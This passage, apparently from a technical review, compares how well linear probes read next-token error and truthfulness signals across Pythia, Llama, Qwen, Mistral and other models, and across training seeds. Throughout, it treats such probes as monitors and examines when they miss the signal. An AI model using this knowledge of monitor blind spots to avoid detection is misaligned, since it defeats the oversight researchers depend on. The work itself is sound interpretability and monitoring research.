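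If the error signal lies along directions with little variance, as Carmichael found in GPT-2, compression could remove it. Carmichael suggests a similar explanation in the code repository, that some combinations of architecture and training recipe push the activations towards shapes where a low-variance direction cannot persist. This is untested, because nobody has measured the geometry and the error signal at the same layers and checkpoints.

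Compression alone can't explain why the 1.4B model lost the signal and the 1B kept it, because Li, Agrawal and colleagues found the three phases in every Pythia size they examined. In their small mathematical model, all three phases appeared only when some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. The 1B and 1.4B models don't differ in either respect, since they have the same training text, tokenizer and width. An explanation based on compression would also have to include how depth or heads change its strength.

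A linear probe can read a signal from a direction with little variance by using large weights, provided the noise along that direction is also small. It can fail if the noise is too large, or if training ends before the weights have grown enough. In the second case, the signal is still in the model and the probe was poorly fitted. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance, then refitting the probe, would help distinguish these cases.

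### Which experiments would settle it

Carmichael calls for training runs that change one thing at a time. A natural design keeps the width at 2,048 and trains all four combinations of 16 or 24 layers with 8 or 16 heads, with the same learning rate and number format throughout and several seeds per combination. If both 24-layer models scored low and both 16-layer models scored high, depth would be responsible. If scores varied with the number of heads instead, the head count would be responsible. A low score only for 24 layers with 16 heads would suggest that the combination was responsible, and large differences between seeds of the same model would suggest that the pattern in Pythia was partly luck.

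Even this design can't isolate depth completely. Unlike changing the number of heads, going from 16 to 24 layers increases the number of parameters outside the embeddings by 50%. Keeping that number constant would require reducing the width to about 1,670, so both depth and width would change. Training the 24-layer model at both widths would show whether the choice of width matters.

The original 1B run took 4,830 GPU-hours and the 1.4B run took 7,120, so three seeds for each of the four combinations would take about 72,000 GPU-hours, roughly half of what one full set of the eight Pythia models took. The same design at a width of 1,024 would need much less compute. It should still show the effect if there is one, since the 410M model scores as low as the 1.4B.

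Some useful checks need no new training. Biderman and colleagues released deduplicated versions of all eight Pythia sizes, and Carmichael's table includes only one of them. Testing the deduplicated 410M and 1B models would show whether the contrast between them repeats on a second dataset. The older release, still available from EleutherAI, contains separate runs of the 410M and 1.4B models with larger batches. Biderman and colleagues also list GPT-Neo 1.3B and OPT-1.3B as having the same architecture as Pythia 1.4B, so testing them would help to show how far the collapse depends on the training recipe. Nine retrainings of the 410M model with other seeds are also public.

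No one other than Carmichael seems to have published such a check. The code is public and runs the full protocol with one command on any model in the standard Hugging Face format, so others could easily run one.

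## Do models of similar size from different families carry the same signals?

Unlike the Pythia models, models from different companies rarely share a training recipe, so a difference between two of them has many possible causes. The comparison still matters because developers often replace one company's model with another's. Carmichael ran the same protocol on 17 models from six families besides Pythia. The table shows three pairs that match in size or shape, including one pair with a Pythia model. Layer numbers start at 0.

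| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Best layer | Confidence-controlled correlation | Output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 2,048 | 25 | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 3,072 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 22 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 17 | 0.290 | 0.127 |
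| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.043 |

The two 3B models match only in size. All seven probes on Qwen scored between 0.225 and 0.288, and all seven on Llama scored between 0.084 and 0.102, so luck in fitting the probe can't explain the gap. However, each model is a single training run. Llama's small remaining score may reflect output confidence. It fell to −0.005 when Carmichael used a nonlinear model to control for top probability and activation length. The same change slightly raised the scores of GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 410M.

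Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same shape, including the width of their MLPs. Nearly all of Llama's extra 0.8 billion parameters come from its vocabulary, which is about four times as large. The gap in their scores therefore probably comes from the training recipe or from chance in training. The tokenizer is part of the recipe, and it affects the labels directly, because models that split a text differently have different next tokens to predict. But Llama 3.2 1B has the same tokenizer as Llama 3.1 8B and scored 0.286, so the tokenizer can't be the whole cause.

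Configuration files confirm that the third pair has the same shape. Hugging Face's *pythia-410m-v0 / config.json* lists 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024 for the older Pythia release. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card gives the same numbers for the current release, and a Hugging Face configuration file gives them for a model derived from GPT-2 Medium.

The two models still differ in other ways. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, while Pythia encodes position by rotating a quarter of the entries in the vectors its attention heads compare. GPT-2 uses the same table to embed tokens and to score them. Pythia uses a separate table for each task, and the second table accounts for nearly all of its extra 50 million parameters. OpenAI also left Wikipedia, the source of Carmichael's test articles, out of GPT-2's training text, while Pythia's training text includes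 it. Training on Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation, because six other Pythia models were trained on the same text and scored at least 0.208.

So the number of layers, the number of heads and the width don't explain the gap in two of the three pairs. No single combination of these gives low scores under every training recipe, either. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B have 32 layers and 32 heads, like Llama 3.1 8B, and both scored above 0.2.

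### How well does the family name predict the score?

Scores are fairly uniform within most families. The six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.214 and 0.275 with no clear trend, and the four GPT-2 models all scored close to 0.29. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored 0.300, and Google's two Gemma 3 models scored 0.216 and 0.191. Llama is the exception, with scores of 0.286 at 1 billion parameters and 0.091 at 3 billion.

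Carmichael tested whether family matters by adjusting each model's score for size, shuffling the scores among the 17 models 50,000 times, and checking how often the shuffled families differed as much as the real ones. The result was p = 0.053. That is weak evidence from a small sample, since there are only six families and two of them, Mistral and Phi, contribute one model each. (In different places, Carmichael counts three or four such families, but the published scores include two Gemma models.)

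The result also depends on which families are in the sample. Leaving out GPT-2 raises p to 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, although Carmichael writes that the test stays significant whichever family is left out. Leaving out Llama lowers p to 0.002 because Llama's scores vary so much from model to model. Llama has the most striking gap, but it is also the family whose name predicts its models' scores worst.

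Distillation also complicates the comparison. Meta trained the Llama 3.2 models partly to imitate the output probabilities of larger Llama 3.1 models, and Carmichael gives this as one reason why the drop from 1B to 3B can't isolate the effect of shape. But distillation alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the distilled 1B model was healthy and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed without distillation.

A single score can also hide disagreement between probes. In Qwen 2.5 14B, four of the seven probes scored near 0.185 and three near 0.251, so none scored close to the average of 0.214. A linear probe's training error has only one minimum, so the two clusters suggest that some probes stopped training before reaching it.

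The models differ less in how many errors the probe adds to a monitor than in their correlations. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 10% of tokens, the probe alone caught 11.4% of all errors in Mistral 7B, 9.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The healthy Qwen model was therefore almost the same as the collapsed Llama. Carmichael calculated a random-flagging baseline only for GPT-2, so we can't tell how much of each figure is due to chance.

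### Answer correctness ranks the models differently

Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) looked in 11 models for a different signal, whether an answer to a question is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The model reads a question with one of its answers, and a linear probe on the last token's activation predicts whether that answer is correct. The researchers put all the answers to a question in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe couldn't benefit from having seen the question before.

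Eight of the models also appear in Carmichael's study, though often in a different version:

| Model | Next-token errors: correlation (Carmichael) | Best depth | Answer correctness: AUC (Cho and colleagues) | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 67% | 0.80 | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.290 | 71% | 0.84 | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.291 | 69% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 81% | 0.93 | 56% |
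| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0% | 0.97 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 69% | 0.92 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 3% | 0.92 | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 62% | 0.95 | 69% |

The other three models, Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2 7B, scored between 0.91 and 0.94, at depths of 61% to 75%. (AUC is the same measure as AUROC.)

Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest score in the table for next-token errors and the highest for answer correctness. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B tie on answer correctness but are far apart on next-token errors. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.64. With so few models, that could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that some models are easier to read in general.

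The best depth also depends on the signal. In GPT-2, next-token errors are most readable about two thirds of the way through, while correctness is most readable at the last layer. Among the eight newer models, which range from 1 to 14 billion parameters, the best layer does not tend to move earlier as size increases. Cho and colleagues write that it moves earlier as models grow, but this is based on the contrast between GPT-2 and the newer models.

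### Why both results can hold

The most likely reason is that the labels measure different things. Carmichael labels every token of a Wikipedia article by whether the model predicted it worse than its confidence suggested. Many of the poorly predicted tokens are unexpected names or word choices, which have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. Cho and colleagues instead label whole answers as correct or incorrect.

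Carmichael also tested probes trained on Wikipedia on TruthfulQA. Among answers that a model gave confidently, the probe picked out the wrong ones at close to chance, with an AUC of 0.499 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.568 in Mistral 7B and 0.556 in Phi-3 Mini. All three models are healthy by Carmichael's measure. A probe that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA itself reached 0.92 in Mistral 7B. The tests differed, because Carmichael's models wrote their own answers and the probe's score was averaged over each answer's tokens. Still, a readable next-token error signal evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe for it can detect a confident falsehood.

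Every model gets the same TruthfulQA labels, so models that have learned more facts have an advantage. Carmichael's labels instead come from each model's own losses. A better model makes fewer predictable errors, so its labels may be harder for a probe to predict.

The studies also differ in their use of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. All of Cho and colleagues' models with at least 1 billion parameters were instruction-tuned, while Carmichael's main results come from base models, which weren't. This seems unlikely to explain the reversal, because when Carmichael compared both versions of seven models, the score changed by less than 0.04 in six of them. However, none of the seven was a collapsed model, so tuning could conceivably restore the signal in Llama 3.2 3B.

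Finally, Cho and colleagues compared their probes with measures of the model's output but didn't control for output confidence when scoring the probes. How much that matters depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, they compared the probes with two entropy measures and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. These three measures had AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models with this comparison, against 0.80 to 0.94 for the probes. Controlling for such weak measures would probably lower the probes' scores only a little.

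On three more ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2 7B, about as good as the activations, so controlling for P(True) could remove much of the signal on those sets. None of the four models in the TruthfulQA comparison was a Llama, so the output of Llama 3.2 3B might be more informative. A baseline that uses only the text of the answers would also be useful, because correct answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief and may be recognisable from their wording.

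*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) also compares Llama, Mistral and Qwen, using probes for hallucinations (made-up statements) in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. When the probe read the activations at the end of an English prompt, the AUROC was 0.769 for Llama 3.1, 0.755 for Mistral and 0.771 for Qwen 2.5. At the answer, it was 0.811 for Llama, 0.894 for Mistral and 0.837 for Qwen. In Hindi, all three exceeded 0.94 at both positions. Changing the test language from English to Hindi changed the scores more than changing the model did. Llama showed no sign of the collapse that Carmichael found.

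### Two class averages do as well as a probe

Cho and colleagues also asked whether correctness has the same geometric form in different models. They used partial least squares, a method that finds the directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels, and kept only the first few. Within this small space they calculated the average activation for correct answers, μ₁, and for incorrect answers, μ₂. A new activation x then gets the score

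score = exp(−‖x − μ₁‖) / [exp(−‖x − μ₁‖) + exp(−‖x − μ₂‖)]

If x is at distance 1 from the correct average and 3 from the incorrect one, the score is about 0.88. In nine models, this distance rule came within 0.02 AUC of a trained linear probe. Using two or three averages per class instead of one made the results slightly worse. The simplest interpretation is that the correct and incorrect activations form two clouds of similar shape, one shifted relative to the other.

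Averages also need few labels. In GPT-2, 25 examples gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the full dataset. With 400 examples from Qwen2 7B, the averages scored 0.907 and the trained probe 0.894.

The models did best with between two and eight directions and worse with more. GPT-2's score fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. The drop looks like overfitting, with the later directions fitting noise in the training labels, because an ordinary probe on all 768 entries of GPT-2's activations scored 0.80. Cho and colleagues instead take this pattern as evidence that the correctness signal has only a few dimensions.

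A stronger test on five models swapped a small set of dimensions between correct and incorrect examples to see whether the predicted label would flip. The best results came with one to five dimensions, but using 32 lowered the AUC by at most 0.034. The signal therefore fits into a few dimensions in these models, though the data don't show exactly how many.

The direction also affects behaviour in more than one family. Adding it to the activations of Qwen2 7B while the model wrote answers lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. The difference between adding and subtracting it was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for a random direction. Across six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, this difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. So the models share a separation between two averages, and their behaviour depends on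 it to some extent, but the averages must be computed separately for each model.

### Truth in base models

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied 20 base models from five families, which removes the complication of instruction tuning. They probed the models for six signals, including whether a factual statement is true. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the answer, so a probe couldn't succeed by picking up a difference in topic. They trained the probes on up to a million labels.

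The measure is probe error, 1 − AUROC. For true and false statements, error fell with the number of parameters N, in billions:

error = A × N^(−α)

In Qwen 2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, which gives an error of about 0.10 at 7 billion parameters. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The other families have different slopes:

| Family | Error after one doubling of size | Error after three doublings |
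|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | × 0.76 | × 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 | × 0.79 | × 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | × 0.86 | × 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 | × 0.89 | × 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 | × 0.93 | × 0.80 |

A difference between two families at one size may therefore grow, shrink or reverse at another. The measured difference also depends on the number of labels. By Wu and Wei's fitted formula, a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters needs about 200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size needs about 1,700. A study with a few hundred labels could mistake this difference in labels needed for a difference in how much signal the models carry.

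Every model's error was within 0.018 of its family's line, so none of the families showed a sudden drop like Llama's between 1B and 3B. The main probe read every layer, but a simpler one that read a single layer at the last token followed the lines just as closely. The evidence is weaker for Ministral 3, which has three models, and weakest for OLMo 3, which has only two, since a line always fits two points exactly. The study shows that a truth signal doesn't depend on instruction tuning, but it didn't include Llama, so it doesn't establish whether base Llama 3.2 3B has one.

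### Sentence structure in small models

The results for syntax differ again, although the evidence is much weaker. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models track who performs an action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. The test had 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. A probe chose between the two people, and the model's own choice was tested too. Guessing would score 0.5.

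| Model | Version | Probe | Model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Base | 0.938 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Instruction-tuned | 0.833 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3 14B | Instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Base | 0.812 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction-tuned | 0.625 | 0.510 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Base | 0.604 | 0.562 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Instruction-tuned | 0.667 | 0.469 |

Of the three base models, the smallest has the highest probe score and the largest, Gemma, has the lowest. But the gap between Qwen and Llama is only six items out of 48, and Lu and colleagues report confidence intervals 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

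The probe scores are also too high, because each is the best result over all layers and five ways of combining token positions. In a 28-layer model, the best of 140 independent chance scores would average about 0.69. The real inflation is smaller, but both Gemma scores and the tuned Llama score are low enough to be due to chance. The base Qwen3 score is much harder to explain that way.

A model may not use the information a probe reads from it, even when the probe does well. On sentences like the one with "promised", Qwen3 14B chose the right paraphrase only 58% of the time, although the probe made no mistakes.

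### Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

So far, most of these models have been dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs in a layer, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A hybrid model replaces some of its attention layers with a mechanism that needs less compute, such as the running state in Mamba. Mamba's most useful activations also came before its last layer.

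"Similar size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) matches such models with dense ones by active parameters where possible, and trains probes on individual experts, which suits a study of what each expert does. A monitor can instead read the residual stream, where the experts' outputs are already added together, without tracking which experts processed the token.

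Nobody appears to have looked for Carmichael's signal in either kind of model. Finding a readable truth signal in them would not settle the question, given the Llama results.

### Which differences belong to the model?

If a model were hard to read in general, probes for different signals should all do badly on it. Llama 3.2 3B does not fit that description, since it ranks near the bottom for one signal and at the top for another. It is less clear whether Gemma 4 E4B does. Its syntax scores were close to chance, but truth becomes steadily easier to read as models in its family grow.

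Carmichael used the same text, method and controls for Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, so the gap between them is a real difference between two trained models. The gap applies only to next-token errors, and we can't yet say whether configuration, training recipe or chance produced it. The best depth and the ranking of the models also depend on the signal, so a developer has to decide what the monitor should detect before choosing a model for its "readability".

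A direct test would apply the same controls to both signals in the base and tuned versions of these two 3B models. If tuning explains the reversal, the base Llama should do badly on truth as well, or the tuned one should do well on next-token errors. If the labels explain it, both versions of Llama should do well on truth and badly on next-token errors. All four models are public, and only the probes would need training.

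## Does the signal come back when the random seed changes?

Nearly every score so far comes from a single training run per model, so luck in training could explain some of the gaps between models. Measuring how much requires retraining the same model with a new seed and probing it again. Researchers have done this for grammar and word meaning in small models, and the signals mostly returned. None of the studies below ran this test on Carmichael's error signal.

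### Many probes on one model

Retraining only the probe, with the language model unchanged, is the repetition that takes the least compute. Carmichael trained 20 probes from different starting weights at layer 11 of GPT-2 124M, close to the end of the model. Their scores ranged from 0.279 to 0.284, with an average of 0.282 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The probes also ranked the tokens almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.993.

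The 95% interval for the average, 0.2817 to 0.2827, is very narrow, but it covers only the probe's starting weights. Suppose scores vary between training runs of the same language model with standard deviation σ_run, and between probes on one run with standard deviation σ_probe. The average of k probes on a single run then typically differs from the average over all possible runs by

√(σ_run² + σ_probe²/k)

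With σ_probe = 0.001 and k = 20, the probes contribute only about 0.0002 to the error. If σ_run is 0.05, the typical error is 0.05 and would stay there even with a thousand probes.

GPT-2 is also an unusually stable case. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, the standard deviation between probes was 0.032, about thirty times as large as in GPT-2. Scores on the 14B model formed two clusters, near 0.185 and 0.251. The clusters remained when Carmichael resampled the data, so a few odd articles probably didn't cause them. Carmichael didn't save the probes' directions, which would have shown how the two clusters differ. Training the probes for longer would be a simple way to check whether some had stopped too early, in which case the clusters should merge.

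Probes with similar scores can still disagree about individual tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, the standard deviation of the probes' scores was only 0.011, but their rankings of the tokens had an average correlation of just 0.784. Two of these probes would do about equally well as monitors but flag partly different tokens. A developer can reduce this variation by averaging the weights of several linear probes. The result is a single linear probe whose output is the average of theirs, so running it takes no more computation than running one of the originals.

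### Retraining Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues studied the harder question of what happens when the language model changes, by retraining Pythia models 45 times. With the original models, this gives ten runs at each of five sizes. They probed the runs for seven kinds of label: parts of speech, grammatical relations, names, word-meaning categories, sentiment, topic, and which expressions refer to the same thing.

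The probes' scores started to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000, climbed quickly until about step 10,000, and then levelled off for most tasks, except in the smaller models. Description length, measured relative to the same model's random starting weights, levelled off at about the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations stay similar across seeds. They plot the spread between seeds as a shaded band around each average but don't give numbers for it in the main text.

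They also report that the curves of the scores over training correlated at 0.99 between model sizes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because all the curves start low, rise over the same steps and then flatten, and any two curves with that shape would correlate strongly.

The main limitation for the middle layers is that each probe reads a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights. If one run held parts of speech mainly in layer 10 and another in layer 14, the probe could learn different weights for each and score the same on both. The results therefore support the presence of the information somewhere in every retrained model, but they don't show that it is at the same depth.

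The paper also reports that the angles between probes from consecutive checkpoints of the same run fell to about 20° by the end of training. These angles measure how fast one model is still changing, not how far apart two runs are. Angles between probes from different runs would be hard to interpret, because each run starts from its own random weights and there is no reason to expect their activations to line up along the same directions.

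Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. They were the only outliers among all 50 runs, and their weight statistics began to look abnormal long before their accuracy fell. A researcher who had trained only seed 4 might well have blamed the model's configuration for the poor results. Carmichael's low score of 0.105 comes from the original 410M run, which is not one of these two, so a loss spike doesn't explain it. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and its 95% interval is about 3% to 56%.

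### Each run makes its own mistakes

A noun is a noun in every run, but errors differ from run to run. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original model using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If two runs choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. They would then answer more than a third of the questions differently, even with the same overall accuracy.

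Probing ten runs for whether the model is about to be wrong means predicting ten different sets of errors, and some sets may be harder to predict than others.

Multiple-choice answers miss some of the disagreement. Suppose one run gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both runs choose the same token, but with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

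KL = Σ p log(p/q), summed over all possible next tokens

Here p and q are the two runs' probabilities for the same token. The divergence is 0 when the runs agree exactly and about 0.23 in the example. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over 4,662 tokens and over pairs of runs, using five of the ten seeds at each size. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What happens between runs |
|---|---|
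| 0 to 16 | All runs give every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | The runs become much more alike as they learn how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They move apart sharply as they begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest |

The average loss fell throughout, so for a while the runs became better at prediction and less like each other. Runs of the smallest models differed about as much at the end as at the start. At 410M, the average may understate how similar the runs are, because seed 3, one of the two with loss spikes, appears in four of the ten pairs formed from the five seeds.

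At the end of training, the runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had at the start of training. Models also tend to make their largest errors on rare words, so the labels for next-token errors are probably least repeatable on some of the tokens that matter most for monitoring.

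The phases may also explain why Carmichael found the error signal so readable at step 256 in Pythia 1B and 1.4B. At that step, the output of the smaller Pythia models reflects little more than word frequencies, so they do badly on nearly every uncommon word. If the larger models go through the same phase, a probe may be able to predict their errors just by estimating from the context whether an uncommon word is likely to come next.

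### The same skill in a different layer

A skill can appear in every training run but in a different layer. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested how well the angle between a word's activations in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

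In all nine retrainings of Pythia 14M, this ability improved sharply at similar points in training. In each run, how much the attention heads attended to the clarifying word ("marinated" or "friendly") changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

The model has only six layers, so a shift of one layer is a sixth of its depth. Someone who picked layer 3 in one run and read only that layer in the next could miss what a head in layer 4 contributes, and might wrongly conclude that the signal had not come back.

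The position may matter less in larger models. When Rivière and Trott disabled the most important heads in the original 14M run, the model became clearly worse at separating meanings. In the 410M model, disabling six selected heads had only a small effect on average and no detectable effect in the best layer. They suggest that several heads there may do overlapping work. They didn't repeat the analysis on the other 410M seeds, so we don't know how far the best layer moves between seeds at that size.

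Skills can also disappear in the same way in every run. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five seeds. Scores on three of their eight tests of sentence structure rose to a peak and then collapsed in all five runs. For example, accuracy at recognising the end of a sentence fell from 74% to 24%.

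In two further runs, Li and Sreedhar traced this collapse to the first three layers. A different head in the first layer was critical in each run. These tests measure what the model predicts, not what a probe can read from its activations. They show that a training setup can regularly produce a rise and fall during training, which makes it more plausible that the decline in Pythia 1.4B would repeat. A second run of that model would be needed to confirm this.

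### Similar geometry, different directions

Because two runs don't share a coordinate system, researchers often compare how each run arranges the same set of texts. One common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put one run's activations in a table X and the other's in a table Y, with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

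where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

The two toy models at the start of this reference therefore have a CKA of 1, even though the probe from one fails on the other. In a 1,024-dimensional space, a random rotation would make a probe's direction almost perpendicular to its original direction.

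A high CKA doesn't even guarantee that a new probe will find the signal. Imagine two runs that share one component with a variance of 100. The first run also has a separate component with a variance of 1 that carries the error signal, and in the second run unrelated noise has replaced it. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999

although the signal is completely missing from the second run. A faint signal such as Carmichael's could disappear in this way without visibly changing the CKA.

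Starting weights can have lasting effects on the middle layers. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained four models of the same design, with 254 million parameters and 14 layers, on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One started on the web text with random weights, while the other three first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data, such as logical derivations or nested brackets. By CKA, the model trained first on logic was less similar to the randomly initialized one, especially in layers 4 to 9, though their perplexities (11.07 and 11.18) differed by only about 1%. Training on logic first is a much larger change than drawing new random weights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much models would differ if only the seed changed.

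Reruns with different seeds also provide a baseline for other comparisons. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of identical design on an artificial language, one to predict the next element and another to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They correlated the distances between inputs in one model with those in the other and got only 0.081 and 0.076 in the two hidden layers. To tell how much of that difference comes from the training goal, we would need to know how similar two runs with the same goal but different seeds are.

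### Does a dictionary of features repeat?

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features from a large dictionary, have their own random seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained them on vectors from Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. These vectors are the model's final output, not activations from a middle layer.

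They trained a second autoencoder with a new seed at each of three dictionary sizes. They then paired features from the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine between its directions was at least 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Features active per text (maximum) | Matched features | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
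| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the dictionary grows, more features match, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so chance can't explain the matches. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. If so, rare features would be the most likely to differ between seeds. When they compared dictionaries of different sizes, they also found that common features were more likely to reappear in every larger one.

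The largest dictionary also allows twice as many active features per text, so its lower share may not be due to size alone. This limit matters even at the same size. At 4,096 features, a dictionary with up to 128 active features per text matched only 72.0% of the original dictionary, compared with 87.0% for one with a new seed and the original limit.

If a monitor relies on a single feature from a large dictionary, that feature may therefore have no close counterpart after someone retrains the autoencoder. This wouldn't mean the model had lost the information, since both dictionaries describe the same frozen embedding model. A linear probe trained on labelled examples might still read the signal from the model's vectors. Retraining the autoencoder is closer to changing the probe seed than to retraining the language model, which could change the vectors themselves.

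### Testing all ten runs of Pythia 410M

To find out whether Carmichael's low score for Pythia 410M was due to chance, a researcher could run the same confidence-controlled probe on all ten runs of that model. The researcher should test several probes on each of the 24 layers, choose the best layer using one set of articles, and report its score on another. The test should also include several late checkpoints, because Pythia 1.4B's score changed by about 0.1 between two such checkpoints.

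All ten runs use the same tokenizer, so the researcher could also repeat the scoring on only the tokens that have the same label in every run. If the runs still differed, the differences would more likely come from the activations than from the mix of errors.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All ten runs score near 0.1 at every layer | The low score comes from this model's design, size or training recipe, and not from one unlucky run |
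| The nine other runs score above 0.2 | The original run was unusual, and the 410M model no longer supports the claim that configuration causes collapse |
| Scores are spread between 0.1 and 0.3 | Luck in training can produce gaps as large as those between models, so comparisons of single runs are unreliable |
| Several runs score well, but at different depths | The signal returns in those runs, but a monitor has to search for its layer again after each retraining |
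| Only the two runs with loss spikes stand out | Unstable training may affect the signal, and the stable runs are the fairer test of the configuration |

Even nine more low scores would not rule out runs with a healthy signal. If 28% of all possible runs had one, nine runs drawn at random would still all score low about 5% of the time (0.72⁹).

Ten low scores also wouldn't prove that 24 layers and 16 heads are the cause. The 410M model is the largest that van der Wal and colleagues retrained, so its size could be the cause instead. Pythia 1B would separate the effects of size and configuration, but they didn't retrain it. Testing the ten runs of each of the 70M and 160M models would at least show how much the score varies across seeds in models that had a strong signal the first time.

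Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten released GPT-2 retrainings from 2021, at 124 million and 355 million parameters. The larger size, GPT-2 Medium, has the same shape as Pythia 410M, but OpenAI's original version scored far higher. If the retrained GPT-2 models of that size all scored high and the Pythia runs all scored low, the gap would more likely come from the training recipe or one of the remaining design differences than from luck.

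This kind of test is much harder for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues knew of one set of ten runs at 7 billion parameters, based on the Llama 2 design, but its checkpoints were not public when they wrote in 2025. Without repeated runs at that scale, nobody can say how much of the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B is due to chance.

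## How do a model's training data and later tuning change what can be read?

Models pretrained with different seeds see the same text in a different order. Models from different developers have usually learned from different text, and most have also been tuned further. Either factor might explain why a probe finds a signal in one model and misses it in another. The best evidence on the effect of training data concerns facts. Which facts can be read from a model depends on how often each appeared in training and in how many wordings.

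### Facts that often appear together

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines why models represent some kinds of fact linearly but not others. It covers 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, in three models whose training text is public: OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

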